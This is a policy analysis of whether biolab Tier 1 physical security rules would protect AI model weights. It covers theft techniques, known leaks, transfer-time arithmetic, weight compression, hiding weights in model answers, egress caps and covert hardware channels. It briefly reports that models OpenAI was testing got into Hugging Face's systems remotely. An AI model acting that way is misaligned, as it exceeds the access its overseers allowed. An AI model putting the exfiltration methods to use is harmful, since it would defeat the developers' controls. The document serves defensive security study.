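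Some of the best-known laboratory failures didn't involve an intruder. After the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, most reported infections with the virus were in laboratory workers or their close contacts. CDC counted at least thirteen people infected as a result of laboratory work, seven of whom had caught the virus from someone else. In 2015 the Defense Department reviewed how it had inadvertently shipped live anthrax spores, and it then replaced its 2006 standards with *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT)* (2016), partly to carry out the review's recommendations. Three barriers and a fast response would not have prevented either kind of failure, because the people involved were authorised to be there and the spores left in ordinary shipments.

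We cannot tell from the small number of thefts whether the barriers are the cause. The Tier 1 rule changed little in many laboratories because, according to CDC, most of its physical requirements were already in place. Comparing thefts before and after 2013 would therefore tell us almost nothing. One commenter told APHIS that existing measures had proved adequate and that the benefit of adding more was unclear. APHIS answered that the additions would not be an economic burden, but this did not establish whether they would prevent any thefts.

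There may also have been few attempts. CDC's cost figures imply that roughly 290 laboratories held Tier 1 agents in 2012, and burglars have little reason to want a pathogen. Suppose that, without any barriers, outsiders would steal a Tier 1 agent somewhere in the country once every twenty years on average. There would still be about an even chance of no such theft in the thirteen and a half years since the security provisions took effect, so we might expect a clean record whether or not the barriers work.

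To measure the effect of the barriers, researchers would need to know how often people tried to break in and how often the alarm, doors and guards stopped them. The program's three categories are theft, loss and release, so they leave out foiled break-ins. No record would include people whom the barriers deterred. Someone who wanted a dangerous bacterium might also have avoided laboratories because several Tier 1 bacteria occur in nature.

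Finally, a theft may go unnoticed. Commenters complained that counting vials was costly and did little for security, because the organisms multiply. CDC kept the requirement but conceded that an insider might still steal a sample undetected, from material in use or the long-term inventory. It argued only that good inventory management gives a laboratory a better chance of noticing. Laboratories must also record the volume of any toxins they hold. They don't have to do this for organisms in long-term storage, partly because of the commenters' objections.

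Laboratories must do a complete audit of the affected agents when they move a collection, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. CDC and APHIS first proposed this requirement only for Tier 1 agents, then extended it to all select agents in the final rules. A complete audit would probably still miss the theft of a single drop.

### The anthrax letters and the insider

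The most serious known misuse of a Tier 1 agent in the United States appears to have been the work of an insider. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The case against Ivins therefore also depends on the FBI's other evidence, and it has never been tested in court.

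If the FBI was right about Ivins, more barriers would not have helped. He was allowed to work with anthrax and could open the doors with his own credentials, so no sensor would have treated his entry as an intrusion. In the Sandia model, the probability of detection at the door was therefore zero, and so was the probability of interruption, however quickly the guards could have arrived.

The select agent rules guard against insiders mainly through checks on people. The 2002 Act introduced background checks after the anthrax letters. For Tier 1 agents, CDC and APHIS added suitability assessments, a duty to report worrying behaviour, and yearly briefings on recognising insider threats. These measures depend on colleagues noticing a problem and being willing to report it. They could reduce the risk considerably, but we can't tell by how much from the theft record, for the same reasons that we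 can't use it to measure the effect of the barriers.

Some physical and procedural measures would make an insider's theft harder. One commenter urged APHIS to require video monitoring wherever staff use or store select agents, a rule that nobody enters those areas alone, and psychological assessment and monitoring of staff. A second person or a camera could raise the chance of detection above zero even when the thief has a valid card. APHIS replied that it had considered these measures but preferred more general requirements, because laboratories vary widely and it did not want to impede their research unduly. Laboratories can still adopt the measures voluntarily.

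## How would model weights be stolen, and is the network the main route?

Expert estimates suggest that amateurs and opportunistic hackers would steal model weights over a network. Organised criminals and states have other ways in, and some of the best-known leaks came from people who already had access. These other routes matter because the Tier 1 rule would have little to offer AI companies if thieves nearly always used a network.

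### Thirty-eight techniques

In 2024, RAND listed 38 techniques for stealing model weights, in nine categories. For each technique, it looked for a real attack on a digital system that had used it. Where public evidence was missing, it kept the technique only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to real cases. The list is therefore good evidence of what thieves can do, although most of that evidence comes from thefts of things other than model weights.

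RAND and its experts then scored each technique for each class of attacker, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The table shows the highest score RAND gave in each category.

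| Category | Techniques | Examples | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including ones the vendor does not know about | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords, extending the reach of a stolen account | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking encryption, hiding backdoors in login systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
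| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Using badly configured systems or less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, imitating a model from its answers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering a site, planting a device, armed break-in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
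| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with a supplier's equipment, services or code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

### Hackers, insiders and intruders

The network is clearly the main route for amateurs and OC2 professionals. Only three techniques give amateurs at least a 40 per cent chance of success: attacking software that the victim has not updated, tricking staff, and using passwords or keys that someone has left exposed. OC2 professionals also have at least that chance when they use a compromised account to gain further access, or send a model a prompt that makes its software run their code. None of these five techniques requires anyone to enter a building. All the human-intelligence techniques and six of the seven physical ones get the lowest score for both classes.

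The gap narrows at OC3, which covers criminal groups and disgruntled employees. Bribery, extortion and planting a portable device all score 4, the same as attacking out-of-date software. Some physical techniques are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

OC5 states have a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one technique in eight of the nine categories. The averages below compare four groups of techniques, but they are rough because each score is an expert estimate that stands for a range. "Conventional hacking" combines the first four categories in the table above.

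| Group | Techniques | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional hacking | 15 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Physical access | 7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

From OC3 upwards, going through a supplier scores higher on average than conventional hacking. For OC5, every human-intelligence technique has the maximum score. Physical techniques have the lowest average from OC3 upwards, partly because the category includes military takeover, which scores only 2 even for OC5. Without it, the physical average for OC5 would be 4.2, the same as for conventional hacking.

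Physical techniques also make up much of what only states can do. Nine of the 38 techniques score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND gives the number as eight in its text). Four of the nine are physical: evading a site's entry controls, getting through tamper-resistant hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. A company could reasonably spend very little on guards if it worries only about opportunistic hackers, but not if it worries about OC5.

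### How much the scores can settle

For its scores, RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the most widely available security measures, which corresponds to SL1. For techniques aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, it assumed that the victim had that defence. Thiergart estimates that most leading AI companies were well past SL1 by 2025, so they would probably be harder to hack than the scores imply. As companies improve their network defences, thieves have more reason to try other routes, so even if the network is the main route today, it may not remain so.

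RAND also counted a technique as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker would need other techniques to finish the theft. So a score of 5 for tricking staff doesn't mean the attacker would get the weights more than 80 per cent of the time.

Each score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An armed break-in may score only 2 for OC4 because intelligence agencies would rather avoid one, not because they couldn't carry it out. They might attempt one if the model were valuable enough.

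However, the scores describe one operation against one target, so they leave out how often people try. If ten groups each had an independent 20 per cent chance of success against the same company, there would be about an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Hackers can attack many companies from abroad with little risk of arrest, whereas a break-in needs people on site whom the police might catch. The network's share of actual attempts is therefore probably larger than the scores alone suggest.

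The experts gave similar answers about conventional hacking but widely different ones about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The comparison is therefore least reliable for states that break into buildings, against which physical rules might matter most. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND notes that many of the nine categories involve insider threats.

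### What has changed since 2024

RAND believed seven techniques could change very rapidly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific attacks. None requires physical entry, and the main developments since then have also been in attacks over networks.

AI tools now make long, patient attacks easier, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published it after an intrusion in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that models OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's systems remotely. If AI agents can do work that once needed a team of specialists, attackers with OC2 or OC3 budgets may be able to do what RAND expected only of OC4. One case doesn't prove this, especially as the agents belonged to one of the best-resourced AI companies. But it suggests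 that some of the 2024 scores for hacking are now too low, and nothing comparable seems to have made buildings easier to enter.

Distillation has also become more prominent. A company distils a model by training its own model on the first model's answers, so its model gains some of the same abilities without the company having access to the weights. RAND scores this method from 1 for amateurs to 3 for OC5. In July 2026, senior Trump administration officials said they wanted to retaliate against Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and other Chinese companies for distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. The accusation therefore isn't enough to show that RAND scored the method too low. Doors and guards don't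 prevent distillation, because it requires only the answers that the model gives its users.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to theft of algorithmic insights, with 44 techniques in nine categories. Their participants rated human intelligence, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores for weights, amateurs get the lowest score for every human-intelligence technique. Most of this difference is probably because people can leak ideas far more easily than weights. The new ratings therefore do not update the 2024 scores, and nobody seems to have published a newer set for weights.

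### Weights and secrets that people have taken

The best-known leaks of weights came from people the developer had given a copy to. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. According to RAND, at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, permanently released a model that was then among the best available.

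Guards at Meta's or Mistral's own buildings would not have prevented the leaks, because the copies were already elsewhere. But the two cases are weak evidence of how a closely held model would be stolen, since a developer that gives nobody a copy can't suffer this kind of leak.

One of the best-documented thefts from a leading AI company involved trade secrets rather than model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets for stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

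The judge set aside Ding's espionage convictions because he found no proof that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026). The seven trade-secret convictions remained, and on 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, describes the secrets as concerning AI supercomputing.

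Ding had a badge and a company laptop, so he did not need to break in. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied material from Google's files into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the door records would have shown him at work in the United States. Someone who tried to take a frontier model's weights in the same way would have to move far more data than thousands of pages of text.

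The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights (those a developer keeps to itself) as of December 2025. No such theft from a leading developer seems to have become public between then and mid-November 2026.

The closest case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, intruders used the provider to reach those machines and affected more customers' data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing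 info during October breaches*).

Fireworks confirmed in an updated notice in November that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. Accounts differ on which breach exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, links "partially created" models to the stolen credentials. The Russian business magazine Инк lists weights among the data intruders reached through the cloud provider.

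On either account, the thieves worked remotely and began with a stolen credential or a weak supplier. The 2024 estimates give both methods high scores for OC3. Greig reported that investigators attributed the October credential theft to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. The weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, and there is no sign that they included a leading developer's closed model. Incomplete weights may be of little use to a thief.

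### Why the record is weak evidence

A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so a company can fail to notice the theft. Even a company that knows about an intrusion may misjudge what the intruders reached. If UNN's account is right, Fireworks investigated the first breach, found no access to customers' models, and corrected itself about a month later.

States that steal a model also have good reason to keep the theft secret, since they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups, such as those run by states, stay in a victim's systems for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

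The known cases aren't a fair sample. LLaMA and Mistral's model came to light because someone posted them publicly, and Ding's thefts because prosecutors brought charges. A spy agency would do neither. If states had stolen closed weights five times, and each theft had an independent one in ten chance of becoming public by now, there would still be about a 59 per cent chance that the public had heard of none of them.

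The record is also weak evidence about how weights would be stolen. None of the known cases involved a break-in, and this may be slightly stronger evidence than the absence of known remote thefts, because burglars often leave a damaged door or an alarm log. But a spy who enters under a false identity would try to leave neither, and a company need not announce a burglary. At most, the record suggests that few people have tried to steal weights by force. We can't infer from it what a state would do if it could no longer get in over the network.

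### What the Tier 1 controls would do to each route

Most of the 38 techniques are ways of reaching the weights. The thief must then get terabytes of data out, either over a network or by carrying away storage media. A bribed engineer, a hacker abroad and a spy who tampered with a server might all send the files out over the network, so defences on outbound traffic could work against all three. The Tier 1 controls, by contrast, depend on a person entering a protected space.

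The table applies the Tier 1 rule to the rooms that hold the weights, starting with the theft route the rule would affect most. It leaves out the regulation's separate information-security clause, which covers all select agents.

| Route | What the Tier 1 controls would do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of storage media by an outsider | Delay and detect, and stop if responders arrive in time | Barriers slow the thief and the alarm reports the entry. Responders can recover a drive if they catch the thief before the thief leaves or copies it. |
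| Planted device | Delay and detect an intruder who brings it in; nothing once it is in place | An intruder has to pass the barriers and the alarm, and an escort may notice what a visitor is doing. A member of staff can carry the device in without setting off an alarm, and door sensors would not react to it afterwards. |
| Misuse of legitimate access | Stop a few cases; otherwise nothing | A suitability assessment may exclude a risky person, and colleagues may report one. A valid card opens the door without an alarm, and an employee who works remotely does not use the door at all. |
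| Compromised supplier | Nothing in most cases | Tampered equipment and code arrive in ordinary deliveries and updates. An escort may catch a dishonest technician on site, but the controls would not protect copies at a cloud provider unless the provider also adopted them. |
| Remote intrusion | Nothing | Nobody passes a barrier or sets off an alarm, so responders have no reason to come. |

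## Could a fifteen-minute response stop weights leaving over a network?

Guards have no reason to respond to a remote thief, but the method used to time burglaries also shows which network defences could work. Karvonen (2024) pointed out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that if a data centre had perfect physical security, the weights could leave only through its internet connection.

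When someone steals weights over a network, most of the delay remaining after an alarm is copying time, so the response has to stop the transfer before it finishes.

### How long the copying takes

The transfer time depends on the size of the file, the speed of the connection and how far the thief can shrink the file first:

T = 8S / (kB)

T is the transfer time in seconds, S the size of the file in bytes, and B the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. The compression factor, k, is how many times smaller the thief makes the file before sending it, so k is 1 for an uncompressed file.

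The table applies the formula to a 2-terabyte (TB) model, which has about a trillion weights. The third column assumes that the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, to 125 gigabytes (GB).

| Speed of connection | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 125 GB | Data sent in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 10 seconds | 11 TB |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 1.1 TB |
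| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 113 GB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 11 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 12 days | 0.1 GB |

These times are minimums, because reading and packing the files takes extra time and a careful thief might send them slowly to avoid attention. The times grow in proportion to the model's size, so a 6 TB model would take three times as long.

If someone notices the theft the moment it starts and guards arrive exactly fifteen minutes later, a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection would already have more than half of the original file, or all of the compressed one, which takes less than two minutes to send. At 1 Gbit/s the thief would have about 90 per cent of the compressed file, and at 100 Mbit/s about 9 per cent. So fifteen minutes is fast enough on a slow connection, as long as someone notices at the start and the guards can stop the transfer when they arrive.

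### Why the guards' clock never starts

When the thief is remote, the Tier 1 response time can start only if someone spots and reports strange network traffic or a misused account. The company has twelve days to notice a 1 Mbit/s leak, but there is very little to see, since a single video call can use more bandwidth.

An incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows that detection can take much longer than response. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They had then used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any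 weights. If someone had been leaking weights at 1 Mbit/s, they could have sent the compressed file almost twice in three weeks, and cutting the response from 90 minutes to fifteen would have made no difference.

### Cutting the connection

When monitoring software detects a theft in progress, the useful response is to close the connection, which a program can do within seconds. If the software notices a 10 Gbit/s transfer after ten seconds and blocks it five seconds later, the thief would have about 19 GB, or 15 per cent of the compressed file, and the theft would have failed because most of the weights would be missing.

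But an automatic cut-off could interrupt service to paying customers, either because of a false alert or because an attacker triggered it deliberately. The company could reduce this risk by having the software slow the traffic first and then ask an engineer whether to stop it. At 100 Mbit/s, the engineer would have 2.8 hours before the whole compressed file had gone. A fifteen-minute limit would be sensible here, but it would apply to the engineer on call, who could be anywhere.

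If the intruder had taken control of the network equipment and the cut-off no longer worked, someone would have to unplug a cable, and a technician already in the building would get there before the police. A company could also wire its door sensors to the cut-off, so that a forced door immediately stops outgoing traffic from that room. This would help against a burglar who tries to send the files from a machine inside.

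On a 100 Gbit/s connection, even a fifteen-second cut-off would be too slow, because the compressed file takes ten seconds to send. For its response to work, a company therefore has to slow the transfer. How much slower it must be depends on how far a thief can compress the weights.

### How far thieves can compress the weights

The sixteenfold figure comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They claim that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", cutting the time a theft takes from months to days. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually no more than fourfold, because the compressed model has to work quickly. A thief only has to get the file out and can spend time and money repairing it later.

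Brown and colleagues tested two small Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model to several sizes, repaired it with some further training, and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. The compression factors in the table are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression factor | MMLU score |
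|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 |

The sixteenfold claim rests on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to fourteenfold compression. That model's score fell slightly, by 1.6 points. The difference between 14 and 16 hardly affects the timing, since the 100 Mbit/s theft would take 3.2 hours instead of 2.8. The reduction would be smaller if the developer had already compressed the model. For a model stored at 8 bits per weight, the same method would make the file only about seven times smaller.

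The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about tenfold compression, although Brown and colleagues repaired it with only a twentieth as much text. They argue that bigger models may be easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, might shrink 160-fold. But they based that figure on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and lacked the computing resources to run full tests of the model's abilities. The paper doesn't show that a thief could compress a frontier model sixteenfold and still have a frontier model, but a company planning its defences would be unwise to rule it out.

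The claim about months and days comes from a separate calculation. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who has already taken over the servers that run a model of GPT-4's assumed size, 3.6 TB. The company inspects all outgoing data, so the thief hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake accounts. They assume up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users are the thief's fake accounts, and that the thief can use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive to carry the weights. Their formula gives the following times at these upper limits.

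| What each user receives in a day | Hidden data per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 0.6 TB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

"Months to days" fits the second row, but it assumes the weights are compressed 32 times, more than either Qwen2 model in the table was. With fourteenfold compression the theft would still take only about 8.5 days. The type of output users receive affects the theft time more than compression does, and adding audio speeds up the theft about twentyfold. As a simple remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from the ones that send out the finished images,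 sound and video, so that the first group never needs a fast connection to the outside.

Their estimate of the thief's chances is less informative. They assume that the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, however much data the thief sends. A thief in the second row would then succeed about 89 per cent of the time even without compression. If the daily chance of detection were 5 per cent, the thief would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time without compression and about 83 per cent of the time with it. Compression therefore helps the thief most when monitoring is fairly good. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sending more data might make detection more likely, and that the company might notice the computation needed to compress the weights on its servers.

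They also tried to make weights harder to compress, but further training made a small model only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy of the weights originated worked better. It survived further training, although the researchers didn't test whether a determined thief could remove it. A watermark could help a developer trace a stolen model, but only after the theft.

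### Caps on outgoing data

An egress cap, which limits how fast anyone can send data out, whether customer or thief, is the closest thing a network has to a security barrier. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to protect model weights. He argued that weight files are so large that a company might be able to limit the total data leaving its servers tightly enough to keep the weights in, even if an attacker controlled every server.

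By this formula, a company that wants the theft of a 2 TB model to take at least 30 days must cap outgoing data at about 6 Mbit/s if the thief can't compress the weights, or about 0.4 Mbit/s if the thief can compress them sixteenfold. The lower cap allows about 4 GB a day, or roughly 700 million words of plain text. That is plenty for researchers who read the model's answers themselves, but far too little for a popular chatbot.

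A cap lengthens the theft, which gives the company more time to detect it. The cap could be enough by itself if the theft would take longer than the weights stay valuable. For example, a thief who needed a year to steal a model might get one that its developer had already replaced.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable states. It adapts a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its version of control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems can read the weights directly. Software limits would be weaker because an intruder who controlled the software could change them. The hardware limit should hold even if every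 other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

The draft doesn't set a numerical limit, so each organisation chooses one that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft also assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the protected models are much larger than the legitimate output that crosses the boundary. Where that isn't true, the organisation needs other controls.

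They suggest several ways to keep the output small. A company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary. It can also remove the model's working notes from its answers before sending them, or combine many results into a summary. Or the protected model can send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out.

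### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use egress caps. The caps were among more than 100 controls introduced with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that might substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes many of the other controls as established good practice but the caps as "preliminary" and more experimental. Anthropic's security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

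In 2025 the company expected to eventually set its limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected, even for someone who had already compromised much of its network. It also found that setting any limit required its engineers to work out how data was leaving its systems, which immediately improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the caps, but claimed only that they made copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It hasn't published the limits, so outsiders can't put them into the formula. The ASL-3 protections also aren't designed to stop the thieves most likely to manage a slow leak: states that specifically target the company, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights.

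Anthropic has since concentrated on more thorough isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, when it updated its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and tested how much productivity would be lost. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". The public roadmap doesn't mention egress caps by name, but Anthropic redacts parts of it for security reasons, so it may not have dropped them.

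### Customers who need as much bandwidth as a thief

The most serious objection to caps is that a company can't set one below the amount of data its customers need, which for a popular service may be enough to carry the whole model. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) guessed that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If so, a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. A reader using other companies' figures suggested that each data centre's daily output and the size of a model might both be 1 to 10 TB, which gives a similar delay.

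Greenblatt had expected something like this. He thought it reasonably likely that a company's total outgoing data would be comparable in size to the weights of its best model, and that caps would still be worthwhile in that case. Thiergart and colleagues need the weights to be much larger than the output because their cap has to work even if nobody detects the theft. They also focus on a different case, in which a company uses its most advanced models to automate its own research on a network with no public services.

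Companies that do serve the public could compress their customers' answers before sending them through the cap, and a computer outside the protected network could restore the text. In tests on real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and colleagues compressed text to about 18 per cent of its size with a general language model, and to about 9 per cent with versions tuned to particular subjects. The company could then lower its cap so that stealing the model would take about five days with the general model's compression, or ten with the tuned versions'. They also tested a method in which a strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker model outside, which would make the theft take 250 days if it always worked. But it recovered at most 72 per cent of the difference between the two models on easier sets of questions and 38 per cent on harder ones, and Rinberg and colleagues do not consider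 it ready for use.

These figures assume that the thief doesn't compress the weights. If the thief could make them fourteen times smaller, ten days would become about 17 hours, and the single day without text compression would become less than two hours. Either would still be long enough for an automatic cut-off or an engineer on call to act.

The worst case also assumes that the thief uses the entire allowance. Another reader of the same post asked whether someone wouldn't notice every customer's request failing for a day. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only a small share. With 1 per cent of the allowance, text compressed to a tenth of its size and weights compressed fourteenfold, the theft would take about 71 days. Text compression gives monitoring software ten times longer to find such a thief, but it doesn't remove the need to find them.

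### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

A thief can divide the weights among thousands of accounts, as in the scenario Brown and colleagues describe, so that no single account receives a suspicious amount. A cap on each user would do little to stop this. A cap on all the data leaving the enclave works better because it applies however many accounts receive the data. It has to cover every exit, though. A cap on the servers that answer customers doesn't protect a backup in another building, and activity logs that leave by a separate connection could also carry the weights.

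Within the cap, the company has to tell hidden data from real answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers against the model. A model chooses each word, or part of a word, according to probabilities that anyone with the same weights and the same question can recalculate. A thief who hides data in those choices has to depart from the expected pattern, so the company can use the check to limit how much a thief could hide.

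Researchers are still developing this kind of check. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) takes its name from statistical tests that stay reliable however often someone looks at the accumulating data, which suits continuous monitoring. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing the text that passes between its internal systems, and has so far found one harmless fault this way. That shows the signing can run at scale, but the fault wasn't an attempted theft, so it is little evidence of how well the system would catch a skilled thief.

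### Training one model at several sites

Developers may want to train a model in more than one data centre at once, which requires the sites to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Exchanging 2 TB once a day takes about 185 Mbit/s in each direction. A connection that fast could also carry the entire uncompressed model out every day, so developers couldn't cap it tightly enough to protect the weights.

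Thiergart and colleagues respond by keeping each weight enclave in one building and forbidding direct network connections between enclaves. Data that exceeds the cap must travel on encrypted storage media. They accept that this might make training across sites infeasible. The only alternative they offer is speculative and covers one kind of training. Staff would carry updates between sites once a day.

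They also ask whether a long-distance connection could ever be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and leave the question open. If it couldn't, a developer would have to train within one site or ship drives regularly. Those drives would give thieves a physical target again, and encryption would protect a stolen drive only if the thief didn't also get the key.

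## What can someone inside the building do that network defences miss?

Network defences cover only the connections a company knows about. Someone beside the servers can avoid those connections, or remove or alter equipment. This is the strongest reason to apply physical controls to model weights, and it gets stronger as network defences improve.

### What an intruder can do on site

The most direct way to steal the weights is to take the storage drives. A 2 TB model fits on one small drive, but staff would probably notice that it was missing, so a careful thief would copy the files instead. A fast portable drive can write about 1 GB per second, so copying takes about 33 minutes for the full model, or 2 minutes if the thief has already compressed it sixteenfold. If an alarm sounded when copying began and guards arrived 15 minutes later, they would interrupt the full copy before it was half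 finished. A thief copying the compressed model would already have finished, although the guards might still catch them on the way out.

An intruder can also attach a device that sends data out over its own radio link, so the traffic never passes through the company's monitoring software. Some equipment already in the server is also useful to an intruder. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper on one of Nvidia's AI chips, explains that a server normally contains a small second computer for remote maintenance. This computer has its own network connection, and a technician who logs in to it can control everything in the server. In its protected mode, the H100 blocks the maintenance paths that could reach customers' data and reports only basic information about its own condition.

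Computers also leak information through their power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who use these signals to steal a model need the device in a controlled laboratory. Picking out one machine's signals in a hall full of servers would be much harder. Judging by RAND's scores, this seems to be mainly a threat from states.

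Barbaza and colleagues studied an attack in which someone alters the hardware before its owner receives it. They modified a circuit board so that it hid one byte of a model's weights in each Wi-Fi transmission. The normal connection kept working while a receiver within Wi-Fi range collected the bytes and rebuilt the model. The change used about 1 per cent more of the board's logic, and the largest of the four small models they tested leaked within two hours.

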